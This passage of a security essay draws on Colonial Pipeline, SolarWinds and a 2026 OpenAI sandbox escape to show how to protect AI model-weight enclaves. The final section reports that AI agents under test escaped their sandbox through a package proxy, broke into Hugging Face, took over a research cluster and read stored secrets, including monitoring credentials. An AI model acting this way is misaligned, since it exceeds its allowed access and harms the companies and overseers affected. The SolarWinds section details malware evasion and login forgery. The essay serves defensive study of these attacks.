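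Blount was under oath, but his account is the more flattering one for Colonial. CNN's three sources were anonymous and may all have heard the same briefing. The timing suggests that fear of spread caused the initial halt. The shutdown began within about an hour of the note's discovery, which left the supervisor little time to find out that billing was down and decide that the pipeline couldn't run without it.

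Dependence on office systems does more to explain why the halt lasted five days. Blount told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that Colonial spent the first week restoring the IT systems it needed to restart the pipeline safely. His operations team had considered running the whole line manually but concluded that repairing those systems would be quicker. He didn't name the systems, and no senator asked about billing. He said seven finance systems were only coming back the week of the hearing, nearly four weeks after the restart. The pipeline could evidently run without some of its financial software, though he didn't say whether that included invoicing.

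### Did the boundary hold?

On a favourable reading, the separation between Colonial's office and control networks worked. The ransomware encrypted office computers and, as far as anyone has shown, nothing in the control network. Colonial was moving fuel again within a week, whereas the Ukrainian distributors still couldn't operate some breakers remotely after two months. If the ransomware had encrypted the control systems too, the restart would probably have taken much longer.

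On the other reading, the boundary failed in practice because nobody could rely on it. A pipeline company separates its networks partly to keep fuel flowing when someone breaks into the office network. When that happened at Colonial, staff could not quickly confirm that the control network was safe, so they shut down the pipeline themselves.

The second reading seems more accurate about Colonial's preparations, and the first about what the intruders touched. Neither is much of a guide to how strong the boundary was, because there is no public evidence that anyone tried to cross it. Blount said that DarkSide's users don't typically go after control systems.

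His one percent standard is hard to meet. Suppose, for illustration, that staff initially put the chance that intruders have crossed at 10 percent. They then run a check that detects 80 percent of crossings and never raises a false alarm, and it finds nothing. The remaining chance is 0.02 divided by 0.92, or about 2.2 percent, so by his standard they should still shut down. The check would have to detect about 91 percent of crossings to bring the chance below one percent. A quick scan that finds nothing may therefore not be enough. Staff need either a boundary tight enough to justify a lower initial estimate or much better evidence of what has crossed it.

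Attackers can also exploit the doubt deliberately. In May 2026, *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin* warned a House committee that intruders can force water utilities to pause service just by targeting their monitoring systems.

### US pipeline rules since the attack

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) oversees pipeline security in the US. Before the attack, it relied on voluntary compliance. Colonial had put off a voluntary TSA security review, and Blount attributed the delay to Covid and an office move. He described the review as a kind of questionnaire and doubted that it would have found the old VPN profile.

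Within weeks of the shutdown, TSA ordered pipeline operators to report attacks to CISA, appoint a cybersecurity coordinator and look for gaps in their defences. A second directive, dated 19 July 2021 in the Federal Register, required specific protective measures. A year later TSA (2022) rewrote it to specify outcomes and let operators choose how to achieve them. The first outcome was network segmentation that lets the control system keep operating safely if someone compromises the IT network. This addresses operational dependence directly, because a pipeline that relies on its IT network may have to stop even if a firewall keeps intruders out of the control system.

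TSA later required more testing. According to Dragos (2023), operators had to test at least two objectives of their plan each year. They also had to assess at least 30 percent of their security measures each year, and all of them within three years. An operator could apparently meet the yearly minimum without disconnecting the two networks.

TSA's *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02E* (2024) renewed the requirements in July 2024 for the operators TSA had designated. The next version took effect on 3 May 2025 and kept the segmentation requirement, according to Dragos' *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025). TSA said in 2022 that it would begin work on a formal regulation, but almost three years later it was still renewing directives. It is uncertain whether the 2025 version is still in force in late 2026.

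The US pipeline safety regulator, PHMSA, focused on manual operation. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, reports that PHMSA proposed penalties of $986,400 against Colonial, including $846,300 for failing to prepare adequately for a manual shutdown and restart. PHMSA also proposed requiring Colonial to test its manual operation plan at every control room within 90 days of a final order.

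### What a weight enclave borrows

A weight enclave can have the same weakness if it uses services that run on the company network. Engineers tend to set it up this way because those services already exist and normally work well.

| Borrowed service | What may happen when staff cut the link | Replacement inside the enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Logins | Engineers can't log in; running jobs lose access to storage when their login tickets expire | A separate login directory |
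| Name lookup | Machines can't find one another by name | A local name server or a fixed list of addresses |
| Job scheduling | The current job continues, but nothing restarts it after a fault | A local scheduler |
| Monitoring | Engineers can't see errors, overheating or signs of an intruder | Local screens and log storage |
| Software licences | A program stops, or refuses to start, at its next licence check | A local licence server, or licences that work offline |

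Each borrowed service also needs an open connection, so replacing it with one inside the enclave removes a possible way in. Giving the enclave its own directory also keeps the research network's administrators out. But a small team then has more software to patch and repair. A company might reasonably leave a service outside if the enclave can do without it for a few weeks.

A company that sells access to its models has a link similar to Colonial's billing link, because the enclave has to report how much each customer uses. The enclave could store the counts and send them later, but managers should decide before an intrusion, rather than during one, whether they will keep serving customers without up-to-date bills.

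### A training run without the company network

Suppose an AI company is 60 days into a 90-day training run that costs $1 million a day. The run saves a checkpoint every hour, and one of the enclave's machines fails about every six hours. At 3 am on a Saturday, security staff find an intruder in the research network and cut every link to the enclave.

At first the run continues, because the chips exchange data only with one another and the next few days' training data is already in the enclave. At 7 am a machine fails and the run stops. Normally the scheduler would replace the machine and restart from the last checkpoint, losing at most about an hour's work. But the scheduler is on the company network, and so is the login server, so an engineer on site can't log in to restart the run by hand. If the company needs five days to clean its network, as long as Colonial's pipeline was down, it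 wastes about $5 million of computing time even if the intruder never touched the enclave.

The enclave has its own scheduler, directory and name server, so it recovers from the failure and the run continues. The company then has to decide whether to stop the run. The intruder can't send new commands or copy weights out through the cut links, but may already have altered the training data or a setting before 3 am.

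Continuing after a breach is less risky for a training run than for a pipeline, because the company can throw away the results. If it pays for the chips whether or not they are working, pausing for five days certainly loses five days of computing, while continuing loses them only if someone tampered with the run. Continuing is therefore usually the better choice, provided that staff keep an untouched checkpoint from well before the intrusion and don't use any new one until the investigation is over. The exception is when there is evidence of malicious code still running inside the enclave, because it could destroy checkpoints without any outside help. If the enclave serves customers, the company should probably stop until it can verify the model, because a tampered model could do harm immediately.

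### Logs that an intruder can't change

Investigators need records they can trust to clear those provisional checkpoints. If the enclave sends its logs only to a monitoring server on the company network, an intruder on that network may edit them, or ransomware may encrypt them.

A safer design puts a recording device at the boundary. It logs every connection, including refused ones, and the amount of data sent each way. The logs go to storage that neither the research network's administrators nor the enclave's can alter. The device numbers its entries and writes one every minute even when nothing happens, so that a gap is obvious. The enclave separately records hashes of the programs, settings and data that the run uses. After a break-in, staff can compare the connections with the permitted list and the hashes with those of the approved versions.

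These records can rule out unexpected routes more reliably than they can rule out misuse of approved ones. Idaho National Laboratory notes that the VPN login at Colonial used valid credentials, so it would have raised no alarm unless someone had already set one for unusual times or places. A researcher's stolen account would likewise produce ordinary-looking entries at the enclave's boundary. Staff therefore also need to take a sample of the logged requests and ask the researchers named in them whether they sent them.

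Colonial found the ransom note only after the attackers had taken its data. If an AI company likewise cuts off its enclave only after data has left, the boundary records will at least show whether the amount was large enough to include the weights.

### Rehearsing the disconnection

Colonial's staff closed the whole pipeline in about 15 minutes. Every employee had the authority to stop work over a safety concern, and they had trained for it. The company had also taken part in tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an imagined attack. These help people decide who calls whom, but they reveal only dependencies that someone in the room already knows about.

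A proper rehearsal for an enclave means cutting its links during a real job and keeping them cut for longer than the longest timer in the system. If login tickets last ten hours, a one-hour drill will miss the failure when they expire. If a licence check runs once a week, even a full day is too short. The first rehearsal is best done on a small job or in the days before a large run, since something will probably break.

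Staff should also practise proving that the enclave is untouched. Before some drills, a tester makes a harmless unauthorised change, such as altering a setting in a test job, and the team must find it using only the independent logs. If the team finds only eight of ten such changes, managers know roughly how far to trust a clean result, and that this level of confidence falls short of Blount's standard.

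The drill should include reconnecting the enclave, because a mistake at that point could let the intruder in. The company should decide in advance what must happen before reconnection, such as new passwords, clean machines at the other end of each link and a review of the boundary logs. Any member of the security team should be able to cut the links alone, but restoring them should take two people who have both seen the evidence.

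## Trusted updates and trusted logins: SolarWinds, 2019 to 2020

The owner of every protected segment has to trust some things that come from outside it. They can't write all the software the segment runs, so they install updates from suppliers. Many companies also let one system accept a login that another system has checked, so that staff don't need a separate password for each one. In both cases the receiving system usually checks a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce.

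In 2020, intruders misused both trusted updates and trusted logins in a campaign that started at SolarWinds, a software firm in Austin, Texas. NPR's *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack* links them to the SVR, a Russian intelligence service. The intruders crossed three separate boundaries, each with its own check, though people usually describe the campaign as a single break-in.

| Boundary | When the intruders crossed it | What the boundary checked | Why the check passed |
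|---|---|---|---|
| From SolarWinds' company network to its build system | Between about January and October 2019 | Probably passwords and access rights | The intruders apparently had stolen credentials and administrator accounts |
| From SolarWinds to its customers' networks | From March 2020 | SolarWinds' signature on an update | SolarWinds had really signed it |
| From customers' own networks to their cloud services | Probably between spring and December 2020 | The signature on each login | The intruders had the signing key, or had changed whose signatures the service accepted |

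### Into the build system

Programmers write source code as text, and a build system compiles it into the instructions that a computer runs. Reviewers usually check changes to the source code, but few people inspect the compiled program, which is much harder to read. An intruder who controls the build system can therefore add code that no reviewer sees.

According to SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* (May 2021), the intruders had access to the company's email and software development environment for at least nine months before October 2019, so they were inside by about January 2019. An earlier timeline in The Hacker News (2021) began on 4 September 2019, so investigators had at first missed about eight months of the intrusion. The intruders spent part of that time collecting files that SolarWinds believes contained source code.

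In October 2019 they tested whether they could insert code into Orion, SolarWinds' main product, which companies use to monitor their networks. Nobody noticed. The program they later used for the real attack carries a timestamp of 20 February 2020. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by one of the security firms that SolarWinds hired, describes how it worked on the build server:

1. Every second, Sunspot looked for MSBuild, the Microsoft program that compiles the code.
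2. When it found MSBuild running, it read the program's memory to see whether the job was Orion.
3. It compared one source file with a stored fingerprint, to confirm that the file was the version it expected.
4. It set the original file aside and put in its place a version containing a back door, which investigators named Sunburst.
5. It waited for MSBuild to finish, then restored the original.

The fingerprint check reduced the risk of a failed build, which developers would have investigated. The inserted code also switched off compiler warnings around itself, and the intruders could stop Sunspot between jobs so that it never left a file half swapped. SolarWinds found no changes in its source code repository, so a developer reading the Orion code there would not have seen the inserted code.

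The Hacker News also mentioned preliminary evidence that the intruders had compromised SolarWinds' code-signing system. They didn't need to, because Sunspot changed the code before the company signed it, and the normal release process then presumably signed the finished product.

### What the SEC alleged about remote access

It is much less clear how the intruders reached the build server. The most detailed account comes from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, for misleading investors about the company's security.

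The SEC's *Complaint* (2023) alleges that a SolarWinds network engineer warned in June 2018 that staff could connect to the company's VPN from unmanaged phones and laptops. In August he told managers that someone on such a device "can basically do whatever without us detecting it until it's too late". He proposed giving full access only to devices that carried a company certificate. The complaint alleges that nobody fixed the problem, and that in January 2019 the intruders used stolen credentials to log in to the VPN from an unmanaged device. They then moved between the corporate and software development zones, using several accounts with administrator rights. The SEC cited evidence that at times most employees had such rights.

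The complaint also alleges that the intruders copied about seven million emails from more than 70 employees, including IT and security staff. An intruder with that access could have learned of an investigation as soon as anyone wrote about it.

SolarWinds rejected the charges. Its *Setting the Record Straight on the SEC and SUNBURST* says that there was no VPN vulnerability, that many organisations let employees connect their own devices, and that the company restricted what those devices could reach. It adds that nobody knows how the intruders first got in. In 2021 the company had named three likely methods: an undiscovered flaw in another firm's product, password guessing, or deceiving an employee.

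The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The SEC acknowledged that the VPN login was only the earliest confirmed access, and the intruders must have stolen the credentials somehow, possibly by guessing or deception. The accounts mainly disagree about how far the network limited an unmanaged device. The intruders eventually reached the build server despite any such limits, though perhaps through another machine. As part of its repairs, SolarWinds tightened the firewall rules between its internal machines, which suggests that the old rules were looser than necessary.

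No court decided who was right. In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the case. According to Paul, Weiss' *SDNY Court Deals Blow to SEC Cyber Enforcement*, the surviving claims concerned a security statement on SolarWinds' website, which the judge found would be misleading about access controls and passwords if the SEC's allegations were true. According to McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025), the parties reported a settlement in principle in July 2025. On 20 November the SEC instead dropped the case with prejudice, which means it can't bring the same claims again. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) gives no reason for the dismissal beyond the agency's discretion. The internal warnings quoted in the complaint are still good evidence that staff worried about remote access, but the route from the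 VPN to the build server remains an allegation.

The well-known leak of the password "solarwinds123" probably had nothing to do with the attack. In November 2019 an outside researcher told SolarWinds that this password, for a server that distributed its updates, was public. Someone with the password might have been able to replace an update on the server, but the intruders had no need to, because the poisoned versions of Orion came out of SolarWinds' own build system.

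### Into customers' networks

Customers logged in to SolarWinds' website, downloaded the poisoned updates and installed them as usual. Their systems could confirm that SolarWinds had signed the updates. SolarWinds released the affected versions between March and June 2020. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020), which made the attack public on 13 December, examined a file that SolarWinds had signed on 24 March.

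Sunburst did nothing for 12 to 14 days after installation. It then checked that the machine belonged to a company's Windows domain and looked for analysis tools and antivirus software. If it found certain tools running, it waited and tried again later. It could also disable some security services by changing Windows settings, which normally requires administrator rights.

Next, Sunburst looked up an internet address under a domain that the intruders controlled. The address contained an encoded form of the customer's internal domain name, so the intruders could identify the customer. Their reply could shut Sunburst down permanently or direct it to a server that would send it commands to run programs, transfer files or restart the machine. Sunburst disguised its traffic as that of the Orion Improvement Program, a legitimate feature of the product.

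A monitoring server is a very good place for an intruder to start. It has to contact the machines it monitors, so firewall administrators tend to give it permissions that ordinary servers don't get. It also often stores credentials for those machines. According to Microsoft's analysis, the intruders ran little risk of detection because customers trusted the signed application and used it widely.

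An unusually strict firewall rule that let Orion contact only SolarWinds' own addresses might still have helped. It would have blocked Sunburst's commands, which came from servers that did not belong to SolarWinds. Sunburst's address lookup would often have worked anyway, because a company's name server usually forwards such requests to the internet for internal machines. The intruders would then have learned that the customer had installed the back door, but they could not have used it directly.

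### From 18,000 downloads to about 100 victims

SolarWinds had more than 300,000 customers, and it estimated that up to 18,000 had downloaded an affected version of Orion. In May 2021 it estimated that the intruders had hacked fewer than 100 of these customers through Sunburst, though the press often reported 18,000 as the number of victims.

The company based the lower figure on a sample of address lookups, which show whether an infected server communicated with the intruders. It had an obvious interest in a low number, but it said the estimate was consistent with those of the US government and other researchers, and the SEC later used a figure of about 100 while suing the company.

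Several things explain the gap. Some customers downloaded the update but never installed it. Others installed it on servers without internet access, where Sunburst could not contact the intruders. The intruders seem to have chosen not to go further at most of the remaining customers. Microsoft points out that they could leave a back door and return later, as long as nobody discovered it. Attacking so few customers also meant that most had no further activity to notice.

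The low rate should not reassure an AI company, because the intruders chose their victims and a company with valuable model weights would probably be among the 100.

The outcome on servers without internet access is more encouraging, because the poisoned update crossed the boundary but achieved nothing. This is fairly strong evidence for blocking outbound connections from an enclave, since FireEye's analysis confirms that Sunburst depended on replies from outside. But the evidence applies to back doors that wait for commands. Malware built to destroy data or alter a training run could arrive with its instructions built in.

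Customers noticed signs of the attack months before anyone understood it. The SEC's complaint describes attacks on a US government agency in May 2020 and on a security firm in October, both through Orion. When the firm asked whether SolarWinds had seen anything similar, an employee said it had not, then messaged a colleague, "well I just lied". A third customer, presumably FireEye, found the malicious code in December. If these allegations are right, a customer with a suspicious server should investigate it independently, because a supplier's assurance that nobody else has reported a problem is weak evidence.

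### Into the cloud with forged logins

At the customers they selected, the intruders wanted email, which was often stored in Microsoft's cloud. They got there by forging logins.

Many companies use federated login, in which a cloud service relies on the company's login server to verify employees' identities. Suppose an employee opens her cloud email. The email service sends her browser to the company's login server, which checks her password and perhaps a one-time code. The server writes a short message identifying her and signs it with a secret key. Her browser delivers the message to the email service, which checks the signature against a public key it has on file and lets her in without ever seeing her password.

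Anyone who copies the secret key can write such a message for any user and give it a valid signature. The message can falsely state that an administrator has just entered a one-time code. Changing the administrator's password does not prevent this, because the forger does not use it.

According to Microsoft, the intruders started from Sunburst, stole credentials and moved through the customer's network until they had an account with high enough rights. They then either stole the key from the login server or changed the trust settings so that the cloud service would accept logins from a source they controlled. Both methods had the same effect, but they require different fixes, because protecting the key does not stop an intruder from adding a forged entry to the list of login servers that the cloud service trusts.

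The public record doesn't give dates for most victims. The earliest customer attack in the SEC's complaint was in May 2020, and FireEye described the campaign as continuing in December, so the forged logins probably happened between those months. There is good evidence that they happened, because Microsoft described them and MITRE ATT&CK's *Forge Web Credentials* (2020) lists the SolarWinds campaign as a known example of the technique.

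Mathew (2026), in *The 'Ghost' in the Database*, traces the method to research that the security firm CyberArk published in 2017, and considers the method still among the most effective ways to forge an identity on Microsoft systems. The cloud services did not malfunction. NSA's *Detecting Abuse of Authentication Mechanisms* (2020) explains that the security of federated login depends directly on the company systems that check users and sign the messages, and that these techniques are not in themselves flaws in its design.

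A protected segment that accepts federated logins therefore depends on the other network to keep its signing key safe. The segment's owner may require a hardware key from every user, but if a login server on the research network does the checking, an intruder who steals that server's signing key can log in without a hardware key. The intruder still needs a connection that the segment's firewalls permit, and a researcher's laptop may well have one.

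Comparing the login server's records with the cloud service's can expose a forged login, provided that the intruder hasn't altered either set. When Alice logs in normally, the login server records that it issued a message and the cloud service records that it received one. A forger who writes the message elsewhere produces only the second record. The comparison is less useful against theft, because the data may already be gone by the time anyone checks the records.

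### What a valid signature proves

To sign a program, a software company uses its secret key to compute a signature from the file's hash. The customer computes the hash again and uses the company's public key to check that the signature matches it. A match shows that whoever signed the file had the secret key and that the file hasn't changed since.

A valid signature can't show what a program does or that it came from the source code the developers reviewed. The customers' signature check worked correctly and would have detected any change made to Orion between SolarWinds and the customer, but Sunspot had altered Orion before SolarWinds signed it.

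An AI company that relied on the supplier's signature and a short test would therefore have admitted Sunburst under the SL5 draft's rule that enclaves run only tested and signed programs.

The company's own signature is more useful than a supplier's if it records that particular checks took place, such as that two people reviewed the source code, that independent machines compiled it to the same result, and that the program ran in a test enclave without trying to contact anything unexpected. The signing system should refuse to sign any file that lacks records of those checks. Otherwise an engineer in a hurry can sign whatever the build server produces, and the signature will show only that the engineer had access to the key.

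The build system for enclave software also needs about as much protection as the enclave. Suppose a company keeps its weights behind strict boundaries but compiles its inference software, the code that runs the model, on an ordinary research server. An intruder on that server can add a back door to the next version, and the company itself will then install it in the enclave. According to the SEC, SolarWinds counted Orion among its crown jewels, but Orion's security still depended on the machine that compiled it.

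### Compiling the same program more than once

A build is reproducible if compiling the same source code with the same tools always produces exactly the same file. Developers can then detect tampering by compiling the program separately on two machines and comparing the files' hashes. If Sunspot is on only one of the machines, that machine's file will contain a back door and the hashes will differ.

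Compilers often write the time, a folder name or a random number into the finished file, so two builds will differ even if nobody has tampered with either. Engineers have to remove or fix each of these values to get builds to match. Until they do, a mismatch is weak evidence of tampering, and they will learn to ignore it.

After the attack, SolarWinds adopted a version of this idea by compiling its software in three separate environments, with different credentials for each, and comparing the results. To alter the software undetected, an intruder would have to make the same change in all three.

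How much this helps depends on how separate the environments are. Suppose an intruder has a one in ten chance of taking over any one build environment. If the three environments are independent, the chance of taking over all of them is one in a thousand. If one administrator account controls all three, as one did with Maersk's domain controllers, the chance may be close to one in ten.

Comparing builds also can't detect a malicious change already in the source code, because all three environments would compile it and the hashes would match. The same is true of a compromised component that every build downloads from the same place. Companies still need people to review code changes, and a fixed, checked copy of every outside component.

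An AI company can do this for most of the software in a weight enclave, because it has the source code for its own training and inference programs, and much other machine learning software is open source. A sensible arrangement is to compile each release once on the research network, where developers work, and again in a protected segment with its own administrators. The enclave accepts the program only if the two compiled files are identical.

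It usually can't do this for drivers, chip firmware and commercial security products, because the suppliers don't publish the source code. The SL5 draft's rule that AI chips accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer keeps out forgeries, but someone who got into the manufacturer's build system could still get a back door past it. A large customer might persuade the supplier to let an independent laboratory compile the code and compare the result. Where it can't, the company should use as few of these products as possible and assume that any of them might be compromised. For example, a driver has to run on a machine that holds the weights, but that machine doesn't need to be able to contact the supplier.

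### Would waiting have helped?

Another common suggestion is to install updates late, so that other customers discover any problem first. But updates also repair known flaws, and waiting leaves those flaws open to attackers who have read about them.

Delaying updates would have done little to protect SolarWinds customers. FireEye disclosed the attack 264 days after SolarWinds signed the file that FireEye examined. A customer that installed every update 30 days late would have installed the back door in late April, and one that waited six months would have installed it in late September, still 11 weeks before the disclosure. A week's delay would probably have kept NotPetya's malicious tax software update out of Maersk, because that attack became obvious after five days. Delaying updates helps against attacks that are noticed quickly, but the theft of model weights probably would not be.

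Delaying updates as a defense also depends on other customers installing them sooner. FireEye seems to have found Sunburst because it had installed Orion and the intruders had attacked the company. If every customer had held the update back for six months, the discovery might have come six months later.

The NSA's advisory shows how strong the objection is. It describes, alongside the SolarWinds campaign, a newly found flaw in VMware's login products that intruders were already using to forge logins. A company that held every update for a month would have left its login server exposed to this attack for a month after a fix was available. Waiting also can't be an absolute rule, because the remedy for a poisoned update is often another update. Microsoft advised Orion users to install the latest version, so they had to accept an update from the company whose previous versions had contained the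 back door.

Testing the update is a better use of the time before installation, though a routine test would probably have missed Sunburst. The back door stayed inactive for up to two weeks, did nothing on a machine outside a Windows domain, and checked for a working internet connection before it went further. To catch it, testers would have needed a realistic copy of the company's network, with simulated internet access and the clock set a few weeks ahead. They would also have had to record every address the software tried to look up, because the unfamiliar domain name would have stood out there.

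Software is easier to test for an enclave than for an office network, because programs in an enclave have so few legitimate reasons to contact anything. Any attempt to look up an outside address is suspicious. Testers only need to notice a connection that isn't on the approved list, even if they don't recognise the malware.

The objection still applies most to the enclave's most exposed software, which answers connections from the research network: the service that takes researchers' requests, the login system and the boundary devices. An intruder on a researcher's laptop can immediately attack a known flaw in this software, so the company should repair it within days, even if that means testing the fix for less time. Until the fix is ready, staff can switch off the affected feature or block connections to it.

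A flaw in a driver deep inside the enclave is less urgent, because an outsider has to get past other controls before exploiting it. The company can usually take several weeks to rebuild and test the update. But it can't put such updates off for years, because an intruder who crosses the enclave's boundary could exploit known flaws there, as Verizon's consultants did inside Target.

A company therefore has to accept some risk both from installing updates quickly and from waiting. If it patches its exposed services quickly, it will sometimes install a supplier's code with only limited checks. Keeping those services small and open to inspection reduces the amount of code installed this way, and probably helps more than any particular waiting period before updates.

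### Monitoring tools with broad rights

Security staff need to monitor activity inside an enclave, and the easiest way is to install the product they already use elsewhere. Such a product often runs with administrator rights on every machine and takes commands from a central server. If that server is on the research network, or if the supplier can update the product over the internet, an intruder could use it to reach every machine in the enclave at once. Orion gave the SolarWinds intruders a similar starting point.

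Much of the work doesn't require such rights. Enclave machines can send logs and temperature readings to a collecting server that has no login on them and can't open connections to them. Because the data only travels outwards, this is one of the few enclave connections that suit a data diode. An intruder who takes over the collecting server can read and perhaps delete logs, but can't send commands back through the diode. The volume of logs still needs a limit, since someone inside the enclave could hide other data in them.

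Some security tools need broad rights because they have to stop malicious programs as well as report them. At the larger Polish heat and power plant, detection software blocked a wiper on more than 100 machines. A company that banned all such tools from its enclave because of SolarWinds would lose this protection.

The best compromise is probably to keep the tool but cut it off from outside control. Its management server sits inside the enclave, and the enclave's administrators run it. Updates arrive as files and go through the same testing as any other software, and the supplier has no remote access. Staff turn off features that report to the supplier, since Sunburst disguised its traffic as coming from one of these. The tool may then be a few weeks behind in recognising new malware, which matters less on machines that run only a short list of approved programs.

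### Logins issued inside the enclave

After Maersk, the argument for giving an enclave its own login directory was based on administrator accounts. SolarWinds adds a less visible dependency on the company's single sign-on. An enclave with its own directory may still offer researchers a web page that accepts the company's single sign-on, to save them a second login. Anyone who holds the company's signing key can then log in to that page as any researcher.

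The enclave should therefore issue its own logins from a server inside the boundary and reject those signed elsewhere. It can still require a valid company login as an additional check, so that people who leave lose access when the company closes their main account, but it can't safely accept a company login alone.

The enclave also has to check the second factor by communicating with the hardware key itself, so that each login requires a response from the physical device. If the research network's login server checks the key and reports the result, an intruder with the signing key can forge the report. An intruder who controls the researcher's laptop can still misuse a session after the researcher opens it, as in Ukraine, but can't log in as someone who isn't present.

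The enclave's own signing key should be kept in a hardware security module, a device that signs messages without revealing the key. An intruder who takes over the login server could still use the module to sign forged logins, but only while they have access to it. The module doesn't stop an intruder from changing the trust settings to accept logins from a new source, so adding a source should require two administrators and set off an alarm that neither can silence.

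Many AI companies train or run models on machines rented in a cloud provider's data centre, and manage them through the provider's control panel. Like vCenter, the panel may let its administrators copy a machine's disk. If the panel accepts the company's federated logins, an intruder who forges an administrator's login can bypass the enclave's own login server. The accounts that control the enclave's machines therefore also need a separate login at the provider, with hardware keys that the provider checks directly.

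Separate logins also make recovery easier. If the company suspects that someone has stolen its main signing key, resetting passwords won't keep the intruder out. Staff have to replace the key, inspect every trusted source of logins and end all open sessions, possibly while the intruder is still reading their email. An enclave that never accepted the stolen key can keep running while they work.

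## One permitted connection: OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026

A permitted exception is a connection that an organisation leaves open in an otherwise isolated environment because people can't work without it. A laboratory network might have no internet access apart from one server that downloads software updates. Staff will still call the network isolated, and after a while few of them think about the server.

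In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing got out of an environment of this kind. The environment's one permitted connection was to an internal service that fetched software packages, which are ready-made code that programmers install. Through that service the models reached the internet, and from there they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They also took over part of OpenAI's research network. No person directed them, and they were mostly looking for the answers to a hacking test.

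### What was connected, and why

The models ran as agents, so they could run programs and use tools as well as write text. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a temporary virtual computer meant to be cut off from the internet and from other agents. In the test, ExploitGym, a model has to find and exploit flaws in a piece of software. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' maximum capability.

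Agents often need packages for this work. OpenAI did not want every sandbox contacting public package registries, so it ran its own copy of JFrog's Artifactory software in the research environment. When a sandbox requested a package, Artifactory supplied a stored copy or downloaded one. According to OpenAI's technical report, this reduced direct contact with the outside and made installation more reliable. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) called the environment "highly isolated" and named package installation as the only network access.

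Artifactory needed its own internet access to download packages, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) points out. Many workloads also shared one Artifactory login, which agents could use to store files there. The service therefore connected the sandboxes to one another as well as to the internet.

### Ten weeks, and several warnings

The dates below come mainly from the technical report.

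| Date (2026) | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file | |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory; an internal team notices at about this time | |
| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator rights over Artifactory; an alert leads staff to the test, which they allow to continue | |
| 4–7 July | Artifactory fails under the load; staff discover the compromise, rebuild the service and resume testing | |
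| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory again | |
| 11–13 July | | Agents enter production systems; the company detects them and shuts them out |
| 16–17 July | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its data is affected | The company announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | Agents take over a research cluster; an alert starts an investigation | |
| 20 July | Staff find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and report them | The company replies that it has already replaced two of them |
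| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | |

The alert on 27 June was for a machine scanning the network. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that there was no need to stop the run, perhaps because scanning a network looks normal in a hacking test. But when they found the compromise on 5 July, they took Artifactory offline, removed the shared login from new workloads, blocked the functions the agents had exploited and reported the flaw to JFrog. The rebuilt service still went back to the same place in the network, between the sandboxes and the internet. An agent used it to open an outside website less than 47 hours after it came online.

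JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) argues that repair speed is now the leading factor in security. The July repair was quick, but it closed only one way through Artifactory, and the agents soon found another. Moving the service or cutting its internet access would have helped more.

### Which segments the agents reached

On 9 July an agent gained full control of the virtual machine that hosted its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the attempt. The agent then reached the internet through Artifactory, because the firewall allowed connections to it.

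OpenAI's first statement gave a slightly different account, in which the models moved through the research environment until they found a machine with internet access. According to the later technical report, Artifactory itself relayed their requests, and the takeover of the research cluster played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. The later account is probably more reliable because it followed a month of investigation.

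Hugging Face had a permitted exception too. It hosts datasets that anyone can upload, so some of its production machines have to open files from strangers. The agents got in through those machines and ran their own code on 41 of them. They gained full control of at least one production server and administrator-level access to a cluster (a group of machines managed as one). In a second cluster, they could start programs with wide access to the underlying machine. They went from one machine to several clusters in less than 13 hours.

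The agents used credentials they found to reach further network segments. Hugging Face restricted network access to its source code, but the agents used stolen VPN credentials to enrol an outside machine in its VPN, then copied four private code repositories. Some internal limits held. When one agent used a production machine's credentials to request more information about the cluster and its stored secrets, the system denied the request, according to OpenAI's technical report.

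Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* reconstructs the 17,613 actions the company could recover from between 9 and 13 July, in about 6,280 groups. The earliest actions took place on another company's machine, which the agents used as a base. The agents were inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days.

Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and that its published software was clean. It had found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers' or partners' data. OpenAI later reported that the agents copied rows from private datasets and downloaded a 731 MB private file from a user's account.

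The worst day at OpenAI was 19 July, when agents broke out of Artifactory onto the machine that ran it and then gained administrator rights over the cluster. They read 956 stored secrets (such as passwords and keys), including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also created new public entry points that may have exposed some internal machines to the internet. Intruders can make this kind of change when a boundary is set by configuration.

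The alert came at 12:03 UTC. The agents read the secrets at about 14:43 and controlled the underlying machine by 15:59. About five and a half hours after the alert, at 17:37, staff began stopping the tests. Most of the serious damage therefore followed the alert. A weight enclave would need a way to cut its links automatically, because agents can do serious damage before staff respond.

OpenAI says none of this affected customer data or its products. This claim rests on accounts from OpenAI and its advisers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers 26 June to 13 July, so it leaves out the takeover of the cluster.

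### What the report says about weights

The technical report doesn't say whether the agents could have reached any model weights. It mentions weights only in describing the clean-up, when OpenAI locked down the checkpoints of the model family mainly responsible, moved them to restricted storage, deleted the copies in their original research locations and began changing the encryption keys.

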